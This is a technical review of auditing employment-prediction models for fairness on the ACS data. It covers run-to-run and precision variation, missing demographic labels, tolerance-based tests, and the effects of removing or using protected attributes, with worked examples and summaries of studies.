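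When Ganesh and colleagues varied both the model's starting values and the order of the training records, the gap varied widely between runs. It varied just as much when they changed only the order, and much less when they changed only the starting values. Within a single run, the gap also jumped from one pass through the data to the next, even after overall performance had settled. They trace this to groups with few records, for which the model's predictions are least certain, and to the strong influence of the records the model was trained on most recently. By choosing the order deliberately, they could widen or narrow the gap in a single pass with little effect on overall performance.

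A small gap from one run may therefore be luck. A developer who trains 50 networks and submits the one with the smallest gap can pass an audit that a typical run would fail, without falsifying anything. These findings come from small networks, which are easy to retrain, so there is little excuse for reporting only one run of a network this size.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how much predictions for individuals vary between training runs. According to Zhang and Chu, the study found that conclusions about fairness can prove misleading once this variation is considered. Two runs can each select 40% of every group, leaving no gap, yet select different people. Someone whose prediction depends on the random seed has reason to complain, even though comparing groups would not reveal the problem.

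When Zhang and Chu retrained the neural network in the California audit with a new seed, 2,594 of its 75,763 employment predictions (3.4%) changed, but none of its pass-fail verdicts did. This suggests that the verdicts about groups are fairly stable, although the predictions for those 2,594 people depended on the seed. This was only one retraining, and the largest change it made to any gap across the study's four tasks was 5.9 points. An auditor should therefore retrain the model several times and report the spread.

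### Running the same model on a different computer

A trained model can produce different predictions on different machines, because chips and software round intermediate results differently. Zhang and Chu kept the model, records, cutoff and audit code fixed and changed only the arithmetic. Standard 32-bit arithmetic produced the same decisions as their more precise 64-bit reference. A faster setting on Nvidia chips changed one of the neural network's 75,763 employment predictions. The default setting on an Apple chip changed 31, all in the same direction, and 27 of them were for men.

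None of these ordinary differences changed a verdict under the study's planned, unweighted tests. With survey weights, the faster setting raised one language model's gap on the income task from 4.999 to 5.01 points. This crosses the tolerance but is not evidence of a wider disparity.

Companies often run large language models at lower precision to save time and memory. This can mean rounding the model's stored numbers as well as its calculations. The table shows the effect on the 24-billion-parameter model's audit by sex. Both lower-precision versions also used vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. The last two columns show results with the cutoff adjusted so that each version selects the same number of people. All gaps are in percentage points.

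| Precision | Selected | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap, equal selection | Equalized-odds gap, equal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 44.7% | 5.67 (fail) | 5.15 (fail) | 5.67 (fail) | 5.15 (fail) |
| 16-bit | 46.1% | 5.16 (fail) | 4.64 (pass) | 5.81 (fail) | 5.13 (fail) |
| 8-bit | 54.4% | 4.17 (pass) | 3.94 (pass) | 5.41 (fail) | 4.81 (pass) |

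The 8-bit version passed both tests that the 32-bit version failed, but this doesn't show that it is fairer. Switching to 8 bits raised most people's scores while the cutoff stayed the same, and 2,044 of the 2,156 predictions that changed switched to "employed". When both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version fails on demographic parity. It still passes on equalized odds, but the difference between the two versions is too small to distinguish from chance.

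The original verdicts were also uncertain. The 32-bit version's demographic-parity gap had an interval of 4.3 to 7.0 points, and its equalized-odds gap had an interval of 3.3 to 7.0 points. Both intervals included the tolerance. The 32-bit version failed the equalized-odds test in only 56% of new resamples of the records.

Verdicts were much more stable when the whole interval fell on one side of the tolerance. Among 60 pass-fail verdicts on the study's smaller models, lower precision changed 6 of the 17 whose interval contained the tolerance and none of the other 43. One exception was the 4-billion-parameter model with the lowered cutoff described earlier. Its equalized-odds gap by sex was 7.4 points, with an interval of 6.5 to 8.1, but the 8-bit version's gap was 4.6. The version that people will use therefore still needs its own audit, even when the interval is narrow.

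Changing the arithmetic or precision never altered a four-fifths verdict anywhere in the study. When a verdict depends on the set-up, a company could choose one that passes. Zhang and Chu therefore propose that the auditor list the acceptable set-ups before scoring and report the range of results across all of them.

### When group data are missing

The ACS file gives a race and a sex for everyone, but employers' records often lack this information for some people. Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 people, of whom 600 say they are White, 300 say they are Black, and 100 don't state their race. Assume for simplicity that all 100 are either White or Black, and that the model selects 50 of them. The auditor can calculate the largest and smallest values the true gap could have.

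| Assumption about the 100 people | White selection rate | Black selection rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 360/600 = 60.0% | 135/300 = 45.0% | 15.0 |
| The 50 selected are Black, the rest White | 360/650 = 55.4% | 185/350 = 52.9% | 2.5 |
| The 50 selected are White, the rest Black | 410/650 = 63.1% | 135/350 = 38.6% | 24.5 |

The extreme cases are unlikely, but the data alone cannot rule them out. A bootstrap interval around the 15-point gap would not include this uncertainty, because the bootstrap resamples only people whose race is known.

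Missing race or sex labels might also change which method of reducing bias an audit recommends, because some methods use those labels during training or when setting cutoffs. Tomar studied this effect on four Folktables tasks, including ACSEmployment, with records from all 50 states and four years between 2018 and 2022. Each simulated audit compared an ordinary model with four methods of reducing bias and recommended one of the five under a fixed rule. For example, one rule picked the method with the smallest equalized-odds gap among those within one percentage point of the ordinary model's accuracy.

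Tomar then hid the race and sex labels of 20% to 100% of people. The loss was random in seven scenarios, and in three others people outside the largest group were much more likely to lose their labels. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons, less often than rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed, which changed it in 53.8% of cases.

Only the scenario with no labels exceeded this baseline, at 60.2%, and the excess was an artifact. Without labels, two of the methods produced exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model, and the choice between them was alphabetical. Treating identical models as one reduced the rate to 43.7%.

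Tomar acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Hiding labels left the sampled records unchanged, but a rerun also drew new ones, so the 53.8% baseline reflects the change in records as well as chance in training. The results support the modest conclusion that hiding labels changed recommendations less than repeating the whole audit did.

These results don't show how accurately an auditor can measure a gap with incomplete data, because the study hid labels only from the methods and kept all of them for the evaluation. An employer with missing records has no complete set to check against. It should at least report how many people have no recorded group and what share of them the model selected, so readers can work out bounds like those in the table.

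### Testing against a tolerance

With tens of thousands of records, a test for any difference at all is almost useless. The neural network's 3.9-point gap by sex has a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, so it is certainly not zero, but an auditor can't tell from this whether it is large enough to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose testing whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance set in advance. They measure how far one group's rate lies from a reference, such as the overall selection rate, in a direction the auditor also chooses beforehand.

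Their proposal separates two purposes. An auditor who wants to certify a violation needs strong evidence, because a false accusation is costly. The auditor calculates a lower confidence bound, a value that the true disparity exceeds with 95% confidence, and compares it with the tolerance:

- If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor certifies a violation.
- If it is above zero but not above the tolerance, there is evidence of a disparity but not of a violation.
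- If it is zero, the data don't establish a disparity in that direction.

With large samples, this test wrongly finds a violation 5% of the time when the true disparity equals the tolerance, and almost never when the disparity is well below it.

An auditor screening for early signs of trouble may prefer false alarms to missed problems. Tang and colleagues offer more sensitive tests for this purpose. With the settings in their simulations, the most sensitive test raises an alarm 12.6% of the time when the disparity equals the tolerance. It also raises an alarm 5% of the time when there is no disparity, so an alarm is a reason to collect more data but does not by itself establish a disparity.

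To audit several groups, Tang and colleagues combine the certification test with a standard correction that limits the share of accusations that are false. Their proof requires groups that don't overlap, so it covers a set of racial groups but not a combined check by race and by sex, in which everyone belongs to two groups.

They did not use ACS data, but the California results show roughly how certification would work with a tolerance of five points. The 24-billion-parameter model's demographic-parity gap by sex was 5.67 points, and its bootstrap interval implies a lower bound of about 4.5. The auditor could not certify a violation because that lower bound is within the tolerance, even though the measured gap exceeds it. The neural network's gap by race, with an interval of 13.3 to 16.6 points, would be certified as a violation.

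Given enough records, the method would flag even a perfect predictor, whose selection rates would differ by 13.8 points. The method controls the risk of a statistical mistake, but the auditor still has to choose which measure to use and how much disparity to tolerate. When base rates differ this much, a tolerance for gaps in error rates makes more sense than one for gaps in selection rates.

### What a report should state

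Zhang and Chu and Tomar each propose a reporting standard. Together with the checks above, they suggest that an audit of employment prediction should state:

- the year, place, age range and number of records, the definition of "employed", and whether the results use survey weights
- the size of every group, any groups the auditor merged or left out, and the number of people with no recorded group
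- the model's inputs, its cutoff and the overall share of people it selects
- the formula for each gap, with any tolerance, the reason for it, and whether the auditor set it before seeing the results
- an interval for each gap, the number of pairs compared, and any correction for choosing the worst one
- the number of training runs, the spread of the gap across them, and how often the worst-off group changed
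- the software, chip and numerical precision, and whether they match those of the version in use
- if the audit recommends a method of reducing bias, every method it compared and the rule for choosing between them

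## Testing whether removing an attribute removes the gap

When an audit finds a gap by race or sex, a common first suggestion is to remove that column from the model's inputs. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as counting a model fair if it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, describes a consensus that blinding a model will not prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that it could make them worse. An auditor can test what removal does in a particular case by training the model twice, with and without the column.

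### The with-and-without comparison

The auditor trains two models on the same records with the same settings, one with the attribute and one without it, and tests both on the same people. The attribute stays in the test data to identify each person's group, so the auditor can calculate selection rates, error rates and accuracy by group for both models. The effect of removing the attribute is the gap in the model without it minus the gap in the model with it.

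Some precautions keep the comparison clean:

- Remove every column that restates the attribute, or the "blind" model will still see it.
- Give the aware model race as separate yes-or-no columns. If it can't use race properly, removing race will seem to make no difference.
- Set the cutoffs so that both models select the same share of people overall, and report the results at the original cutoffs too.
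- Compare the same pair of groups in both models, since the groups with the highest and lowest rates may change.

The confidence interval for the effect should be paired, because both models are tested on the same people. Suppose an auditor tests them on 1,000 employed women, and the aware model correctly classifies 850 and the blind model 830, a drop of two points. The models give the same prediction for 960 of the women, while 30 are classified correctly only by the aware model and 10 only by the blind one. Only those 40 women contribute to the difference, and a paired calculation gives a margin of error of 1.2 points, so the drop is between 0.8 and 3.2 points. Treating the results as two separate samples would give a margin of 3.2 points, which would suggest that the drop could easily be chance.

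The auditor can bootstrap the difference in the gap between groups for the models trained with and without the attribute. For each resample, the auditor draws people at random, uses both models' predictions for them to calculate each model's gap, and subtracts one gap from the other. The bootstrap doesn't capture variation from randomness in training, so the auditor should also train both models several times and should not read much into an effect smaller than the spread between runs.

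If deleting the attribute's column doesn't change the gap, the other inputs may carry the same information. Or the column may have added nothing, because people who give the same answers to the other questions are equally likely to have a job whatever their group. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor has to check how well the other inputs predict the attribute.

### A gap that removal cannot touch

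Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a degree, and a model selects everyone with a degree and nobody else. Two people with the same schooling always get the same result, whatever their group. The selection rates are still 60% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. Deleting the group column would not change these rates, because the model doesn't use it.

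The degree is a weak proxy here. Someone who guessed "A" for every degree holder and "B" for everyone else would be right for 60% of each group. Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one, and sometimes the remaining inputs reveal the deleted attribute completely. Researchers call this redundant encoding. In ACSEmployment, for example, CIT fully determines NATIVITY. None of the inputs reveals race this directly, but citizenship, schooling and household arrangements all carry some information about it.

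A proxy can also be a good predictor in its own right. If degree holders are more likely to work, removing the degree column would make the model less accurate for both groups. Whether an employer may legally use degrees to select applicants depends partly on the job.

### A gap that removal widens

Removing an attribute can also do harm when there are no proxies. For example, a flexible model might be trained on 400 people, 100 in each combination of sex and marital status. It learns the employment rate of every group it can distinguish and selects people whose score is above 50%. The aware model distinguishes all four groups, but the blind model, which doesn't use sex, distinguishes only married and unmarried people.

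| | Employed | Aware model's score | Blind model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 80 of 100 | 80%, selected | 60%, selected |
| Unmarried men | 40 of 100 | 40%, not selected | 47.5%, not selected |
| Married women | 40 of 100 | 40%, not selected | 60%, selected |
| Unmarried women | 55 of 100 | 55%, selected | 47.5%, not selected |

In these invented data, married men are more likely to be employed than unmarried men, while married women are less likely to be employed than unmarried women. The blind model averages the two patterns, so it links marriage to higher employment for both sexes because the pattern is stronger among men. The next table shows the effects and adds a plain logistic regression that uses sex as an input.

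| | Aware, flexible | Blind | Aware, plain logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, men | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Selection rate, women | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate, men | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| True-positive rate, women | 57.9% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| False-positive rate, men | 25.0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| False-positive rate, women | 42.9% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Equalized-odds gap, in points | 17.9 | 32.1 | 57.9 |
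| Accuracy | 63.8% | 56.3% | 51.3% |

Removing sex from the flexible model changes nothing for men, but the share of employed women the model correctly selects falls from 57.9% to 42.1%. The gap in true-positive rates grows from 8.8 points to 24.6, and the model also wrongly selects women without jobs more often. Both versions select exactly half of each sex, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would find an impact ratio of 1 before and after and miss the increase in errors among women.

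The plain logistic regression gives the opposite result on the same data. It can't represent a pattern that reverses between the sexes, so it gives the four groups scores of about 66%, 54%, 54% and 41%, in the order of the first table. It selects all the men but only the married women. Removing sex from this model narrows its equalized-odds gap from 57.9 points to 32.1 and makes it more accurate. The effect of removal depends on the model as well as the data, so a result for logistic regression may not hold for boosted trees.

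### How well the other inputs predict the attribute

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposes a test for proxies. The auditor tries to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. If the predictions are poor enough, no model based on those inputs can fail the four-fifths rule.

The test uses the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when one group is much smaller than the other. If 5% of people have a disability, someone who always guesses "no disability" is right 95% of the time but never identifies a disabled person. That strategy has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

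The threshold for the test follows from a short argument. Let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that a rule selects. If the rule only just fails the four-fifths test, it selects a share 1.25β of the advantaged group. Now use the rule to guess group membership, by guessing "advantaged" for everyone it selects and "disadvantaged" for everyone else. The guess is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group and 1 − 1.25β of the advantaged group, so its balanced error rate is

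(β + 1 − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8

A rule with a worse impact ratio would give an even better guess, so every rule that fails the four-fifths test can be used to predict the attribute with an error at or below this threshold. If the best possible predictor has a higher error, every rule that selects at least a share β of the disadvantaged group passes the test.

In the degree example, β is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.45. Guessing the group from the degree has a balanced error rate of 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the test correctly flags the data.

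Feldman and colleagues tried the test on three datasets, including UCI Adult, and on versions they had altered to weaken the link with the protected attribute. They trained three types of model on the data, and no model trained on a dataset that passed the test produced disparate impact.

A pass is informative if the predictor is strong, but a flag is easy to trigger. With β at 0.40, predictions of the attribute from the inputs need to beat a coin toss by only five points. At a selection rate of 2%, which is plausible for a popular job, the error threshold is 49.75%, so almost any trace of the attribute in the inputs triggers a flag. A flag also shows only that some rule based on these inputs could fail, and the model under audit may use them harmlessly.

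The test only covers selection rates. In the marriage example, half of each sex is married, so marital status predicts sex no better than chance and the inputs pass the test. The blind model selects men and women at equal rates, as the test guarantees, but its equalized-odds gap is still 32 points.

### Traces of race in ACSEmployment

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* provides evidence about proxies for race on this benchmark through its second model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector". This logistic regression predicts which of two racial groups a person belongs to from each input's contribution to a boosted-tree model's predictions. The contributions are Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it.

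The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the inspector guesses. For White and Black people, the AUC is the chance that the inspector gives a randomly chosen Black person a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen White person. The AUC on ACSEmployment ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across pairs of groups, and a separate run over 100 random samples gave somewhat higher averages. The table shows the AUC for five of the nine pairs, including when the inspector sees only the final prediction.

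| Pair | AUC from the inputs' contributions | AUC from predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Asian and Black | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Asian and multiracial | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| White and other race | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Other race and Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Race was the group label and apparently not an input, so the scores mean that other inputs carry information about race into the predictions. What the inspector sees is calculated from those inputs, so the inputs must predict race at least as well. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a balanced error rate of about 41%, if the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. If a model selects about 40% of Black people, Feldman and colleagues' test flags any error rate below 45%, so it would flag even the White and Black pair. Deleting the race column therefore can't guarantee that a model trained on this task will pass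 the four-fifths rule.

The traces of race are weak, however. At an AUC of 0.62, the two groups overlap so much that the model could rarely infer one person's race, so a blind model on this task is not equivalent to one that is given race.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment. A model might favor a group through one input and penalize it through another, and the two effects could cancel out. The comparison between White people and people of another race fits this description, since the inspector separates the two groups fairly well by the contributions but hardly at all by the predictions.

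A high score from the inspector can come from a difference in the groups' makeup, and it doesn't establish disparate treatment in the legal sense. For example, a model that uses only age treats all 20-year-olds alike, yet an inspector could partly separate multiracial from White Americans, because multiracial Americans are younger on average. Ferrara, who helped to develop the inspector, therefore goes too far in regarding any score better than chance as proof that the model treats the groups differently.

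The inspector has one advantage over a test on the raw inputs: it ignores inputs the model doesn't use. In a simulation where one input was associated with the group but had no effect on the outcome, the test on raw inputs gave a false positive and the inspector didn't. As with any test of this kind, the result also depends on how well the inspector predicts. In another experiment, the AUC for the same boosted-tree model was 0.63 when the inspector was a decision tree and 0.82 when it was a logistic regression.

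### Dropping the disability flag but keeping the difficulties

Disability is the clearest case of redundant encoding in ACSEmployment. If an auditor deletes DIS but keeps DEAR, DEYE and DREM, a recorded difficulty with hearing, vision or cognition still proves that the person has a disability.

Bixby's figures for US-born people aged 25 to 64 give a rough estimate of how many disabled people remain identifiable after DIS is removed. The share is 41.6% if everyone with a hearing or vision difficulty also has a cognitive one, and 79.8% if the three difficulties don't overlap at all. Nobody without a disability has a yes in the columns for these difficulties, so the balanced error rate of predicting DIS from them is between 10% and 29%. If the selection rate for disabled people equals their employment rate of 33.5%, the threshold in Feldman and colleagues' test is about 46%. The error rate is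 well below that, so dropping DIS alone fails the test.

Removing the disability code, DIS, can leave other evidence of a disability in a person's record. *Auditing Racial Bias in an Employment Prediction Tool* (Wieman, 2023), a student exercise on data from Delaware, prints the first few rows of its file, which include two disabled men. One is 87 and also has a code for a cognitive difficulty, which would remain in his record without DIS. The other is 83 and has none of the three listed difficulties. Without DIS, his record would no longer state that he is disabled, though his age and the code showing that he lives in an institution strongly suggest it.

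Removal would therefore affect disabled people unevenly. Suppose that 60 of 100 disabled people report one of the three difficulties and 40 have only others, such as trouble walking. Twenty of the 60 and 14 of the 40 have jobs. If we set aside inputs unrelated to disability, a model that sees DIS predicts "not employed" for all 100. Without DIS, it still predicts "not employed" for the 60, but it can't distinguish the 40 from people without a disability, most of whom work, so it predicts "employed" for all 40.

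| | With DIS | Without DIS | Without all four columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people selected | 0 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Employed and selected | 0 of 34 | 14 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Not employed but selected | 0 of 66 | 26 of 66 | 66 of 66 |

The selection rate rises from 0% to 40%, but 26 of the 40 new selections are wrong and deaf people gain nothing. The 40 people selected might welcome the mistake if the prediction decided who got an interview. But using it to decide who got help finding work would take that help away from 26 people who needed it.

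Deleting all four columns treats the 100 people alike. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this "suppression", removing the attribute and also the inputs that correlate strongly with it. It is hard to decide which inputs to remove. Age is also a proxy for disability, since half of Americans with a disability are 65 or over, but a model without age will predict employment badly for everyone.

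### Experiments on real data

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested removing an attribute on four policy problems. They tested it despite its known weaknesses because policymakers, companies and students kept proposing it. In each problem, a model ranks people, buildings or projects by risk, and an organization can act on a fixed number at the top of the list. The researchers trained models on past data and tested them on later data, measuring fairness as the ratio of the groups' true-positive rates. The original models had disparities of 30% to 100%.

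| Problem | Attribute removed | Number of inputs | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | Race | 3,465 | Somewhat less fair on average |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Median income | 1,657 | None, on fairness or precision |
| Help for schools' projects that may not find funding, US | Poverty level | 319 | Somewhat fairer |
| Support for students likely to drop out, El Salvador | Age relative to grade | 220 | Somewhat fairer, with a moderate loss of precision |

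Removing the attribute helped in two problems but didn't close the gap in either. It had no effect in a third problem and made things worse in a fourth. Lamba and colleagues give two reasons to expect mixed results. Other inputs may stand in for the missing attribute, and the attribute may help a model learn patterns that make it more accurate for the disadvantaged group. The marriage example illustrates the second reason.

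The two problems in which removal helped are those with the fewest inputs. This makes sense, because a model with thousands of inputs is more likely to have good substitutes for a removed one. In San Jose, for example, the inputs included house prices and census data, which probably reveal an area's income almost exactly. Four cases are too few to establish the pattern, and only one of them removed race, while none removed sex or disability.

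#### Removing every trace

If proxies are the problem, the next step is to remove all information about the group from what the model uses. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, using UCI Adult, Dutch census data and several other datasets. Their models never receive the protected attribute as an input. Each model turns its inputs into a representation, a list of numbers from which it makes the prediction. The researchers trained separate models to recover the group from that representation, and then tried to alter the representation so that its distribution was the same in both groups.

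| | Group recoverable (0.5 is chance) | AUC for the outcome | Demographic-parity gap, in points | Equalized-odds gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, attribute withheld | 0.93 | 0.89 | 40 | 28 |
| Adult, traces removed | 0.58 | 0.79 | 4 | 40 |
| Dutch census, attribute withheld | 0.77 | 0.90 | 30 | 5 |
| Dutch census, traces removed | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1 | 31 |

The rows with the attribute withheld describe ordinary blind models. On Adult, the group was still easy to recover and the selection gap was 40 points. Removing the traces of the group nearly closed that gap, but it made the predictions much worse and the error rates more unequal. On the Dutch data, a model with almost equal error rates had a 31-point selection gap. The sizes of these gaps may not reflect the real populations, because the study also varied the base rates. In some versions, it deleted half or three-quarters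 of the positive cases in the group that had fewer of them.

The error gap has to appear when base rates differ. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B are employed, and a model must select 50 from each. Even with perfect knowledge, it has to miss 10 workers in group A and wrongly select 10 people without jobs in group B. Its true-positive rates are then 83% and 100%, and its false-positive rates are 0% and 17%. In general, if a model selects two groups at the same rate, their overall error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which here is 20 points.

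For sex, this minimum is only 6.5 points in the California test set, and ordinary models already make far more errors than that. For disability, it is 36.7 points among Americans aged 16 to 64, so a model that selected disabled and non-disabled people at the same rate would have to average at least an 18% error rate across the two groups.

Parikh and colleagues also found that most of the well-known methods for removing group information fail to do so. The models in earlier studies had kept much of that information, which may explain why those studies reported that the methods made models fairer. All these methods need the protected attribute during training to find its traces, so an organization that never collected it can't use them.

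### Two student audits without race

No published study appears to compare ACSEmployment models trained with and without race, sex or disability. In April 2023, two students posted course exercises of the kind set in *Auditing Bias*, but these tested only models without race as an input, using race just to measure the gaps. Both used 2018 records and kept children in the data.

Wieman trained a logistic regression for Delaware on 15 inputs and interactions between pairs of them. Greenburg (2023), in *Auditing Allocative Bias*, trained boosted trees for Alabama on six inputs: schooling, marital status, age, disability, sex and birth in or outside the US. Both models were right for about 81% of people. The base rates in the table and Delaware's positive predictive values are calculated from the other rates the students reported.

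| | Delaware, White | Delaware, Black | Alabama, White | Alabama, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the test set | 46.5% | 36.4% | 42.9% | 36.1% |
| Selection rate | 49.9% | 46.5% | 43.3% | 39.4% |
| True-positive rate | 84.0% | 85.2% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| False-positive rate | 20.2% | 24.4% | 17.0% | 17.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 78.3% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 72.3% |

Both blind models select White people more often than Black people, but the gap is smaller than the actual gap in employment. Their impact ratios are 0.93 in Delaware and 0.91 in Alabama, compared with 0.78 and 0.84 for a perfect predictor. In Alabama, the error rates for the two groups are almost identical, but the model's positive predictions are correct less often for Black people. This follows from Chouldechova's identity when groups have the same error rates but different base rates.

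Wieman's exercise reports positive predictive values of 80.6% and 77.8%, but these are wrong because the code calculates them from error rates as if half of each group were employed. The correct values differ by almost 12 points rather than 2.8, with an interval of roughly 3 to 20. Part of that difference comes from an unlucky split of the records. The employment rate of Black people was 44.3% in the training data but 36.4% among the 316 in the test set, so the model learned a higher rate than the test set had. The difference in false-positive rates, which Wieman discusses, could be due to chance.

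Adding more groups changes the audit result in Alabama. Greenburg's model selects 52.9% of Asian people and 31.4% of multiracial people, an impact ratio of 0.59, although the employment rates in the training data differ by about as much. The test set includes only 104 Asian people. Disability was the model's third most important input, after age and schooling and well ahead of sex. The exercise audits the model for race, but removing disability would probably have changed more predictions.

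Greenburg says that combinations of other inputs can mimic the effect of race. That is plausible, but neither exercise tests it, because neither student trained a second model that included race. Adding the race column and running the code again would show whether the gaps become larger, become smaller or stay the same.

### When removal does work

Removing an attribute guarantees that two people who differ only in that attribute get the same prediction. Some people consider this the whole of fairness, and the legal and moral arguments for that view don't depend on what happens to the gap. *FairPFN* (2025) offers some evidence on how removal affects individual predictions in UCI Adult, comparing models with a reference designed to remove the attribute's causal effect. A baseline labeled "unaware" differed from the reference by 0.02 on average, and one labeled "unfair", presumably the same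 model with the attribute, differed by 0.05. Both differences varied a good deal between people, and neither measures a gap between groups.

Removal is also likely to narrow a selection gap when the model had been using the attribute against a group and the other inputs are only weakly related to that attribute. Removal was harmful in the original marriage example, but it helps if 45 of the 100 unmarried women are employed instead of 55. The flexible aware model then selects no women, because neither married nor unmarried women reach the cutoff. The blind model selects the married women, so selection rates go from 50% for men and 0% for women to 50% for both. The equalized-odds gap falls from 66.7 points to 27.2, and accuracy drops from 63.8% to 58.8%.

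The case for removal is strongest when the labels are biased. Suppose a firm's managers used to reject half of all qualified women because of their sex, and a model is trained on their decisions. If sex is an input, the model will learn to score women lower. Removing it prevents this unless other inputs, such as a women's college or a gap in employment, reveal the applicant's sex. The resulting drop in accuracy wouldn't count against removal, because it would only mean that the model reproduces the managers' discrimination less closely. ACSEmployment can't test this argument well because it records no hiring decisions.

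If an attribute adds no information beyond the model's other inputs, as in Pfohl and colleagues' covariate shift setting, removing it does not lower accuracy or change the gap.

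## Using the attribute to narrow the gap

A developer can keep race or sex in the data and use it to shrink a gap. The simplest way is to leave the trained model unchanged and give each group its own cutoff. Other methods use the attribute only during training, so the finished model makes predictions without it. In a comparison of 11,000 models, separate cutoffs matched or beat every other method tested. But they require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and they may be unlawful in hiring.

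### Separate cutoffs for 200 invented people

Suppose a model gives calibrated scores to two groups of 100 people.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: employed | Group B: people | Group B: employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.2 or less | 20 | 4 | 50 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 45 |

With a single cutoff of 0.5, the model selects 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. The developer can equalize the selection rates without changing the total by raising group A's cutoff to 0.7 and lowering group B's to 0.3, which gives 50 selections in each group. To equalize the true-positive rates, the developer only needs to lower group B's cutoff to 0.3 and can leave group A's at 0.5. The model then selects 48 of the 60 employed people in group A and 36 of the 45 in group B, or 80% of each.

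| | One cutoff | Equal selection rates | Equal true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs, A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| Selected, A and B | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 50 |
| True-positive rates | 80.0% and 71.1% | 70.0% and 80.0% | 80.0% and 80.0% |
| False-positive rates | 30.0% and 14.5% | 20.0% and 25.5% | 30.0% and 25.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 |
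| Accuracy | 77.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Who loses a positive prediction | | 10 people in A, 6 of them employed | Nobody |
| Who gains one | | 10 people in B, 4 of them employed | 10 people in B, 4 of them employed |

With equal selection rates, ten people in group A, all with a score of 0.6, lose their positive prediction, while ten people in group B with a score of 0.4 gain one. The gap in true-positive rates reverses, from 8.9 points in group A's favor to 10 points in group B's. With equal true-positive rates, no one in group A loses a positive prediction, but only because the number of selections rises to 110. If a program had exactly 100 places, some people in group A would lose theirs.

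The false-positive rates still differ by 4.5 points after the true-positive rates match. The developer could close that gap too by picking one in twelve people in group B at random, ignoring their scores, and selecting 80% of them by lot. Group B's true-positive rate would stay at 80% and its false-positive rate would rise to 30%. This would bring the equalized-odds gap to zero, but only by making the predictions for group B worse, and nobody in group A would gain anything.

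Separate cutoffs lose little accuracy because they change the least certain decisions first. Switching someone with a score of 0.6 from yes to no loses 0.2 correct predictions on average, since the yes would be right 60% of the time and the no 40%. The same switch at a score of 0.9 loses 0.8. A developer who always makes the switch that loses the least accuracy for each point of gap it closes ends up with one cutoff per group. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) proves that no rule is more accurate than this one under the same limit on the selection gap, provided the scores are the true probabilities.

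### Cruz and Hardt's comparison of 11,000 models

Real scores are estimates, so the proof doesn't show which method works best in practice. Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on separate cutoffs. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes confounded the earlier comparisons. Researchers often started from different models, so a new method could look better just because its model was better. They also compared cutoffs that closed the gap completely with methods that closed only part of it, and closing only part of the gap reduces accuracy less.

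Cruz and Hardt tested the methods on five Folktables tasks, including ACSEmployment, and on a survey of medical spending. For the census tasks, they measured the equalized-odds gap between the four largest race categories (White, Black, Asian and "some other race"). They paired four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, two that alter the data before training and three that change the training itself. They trained each of the 20 resulting combinations, which included the ordinary models alone, 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for 1,000 models per task. They then repeated the census tasks with only White and Black people.

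Their remedy for the unequal starting points is "unprocessing". Suppose an ordinary model is 83% accurate with a gap of 10 points, and a model trained for fairness is 81% accurate with a gap of 3 points. Neither is clearly better. The comparison then takes these steps:

1. Take the fairness-trained model's scores and choose group cutoffs purely for accuracy, ignoring the gap. Its accuracy might rise to 82% and its gap to 9 points.
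2. Compare this figure with the ordinary model's 83%. Both models are now free of any constraint, and the ordinary model has the better scores.
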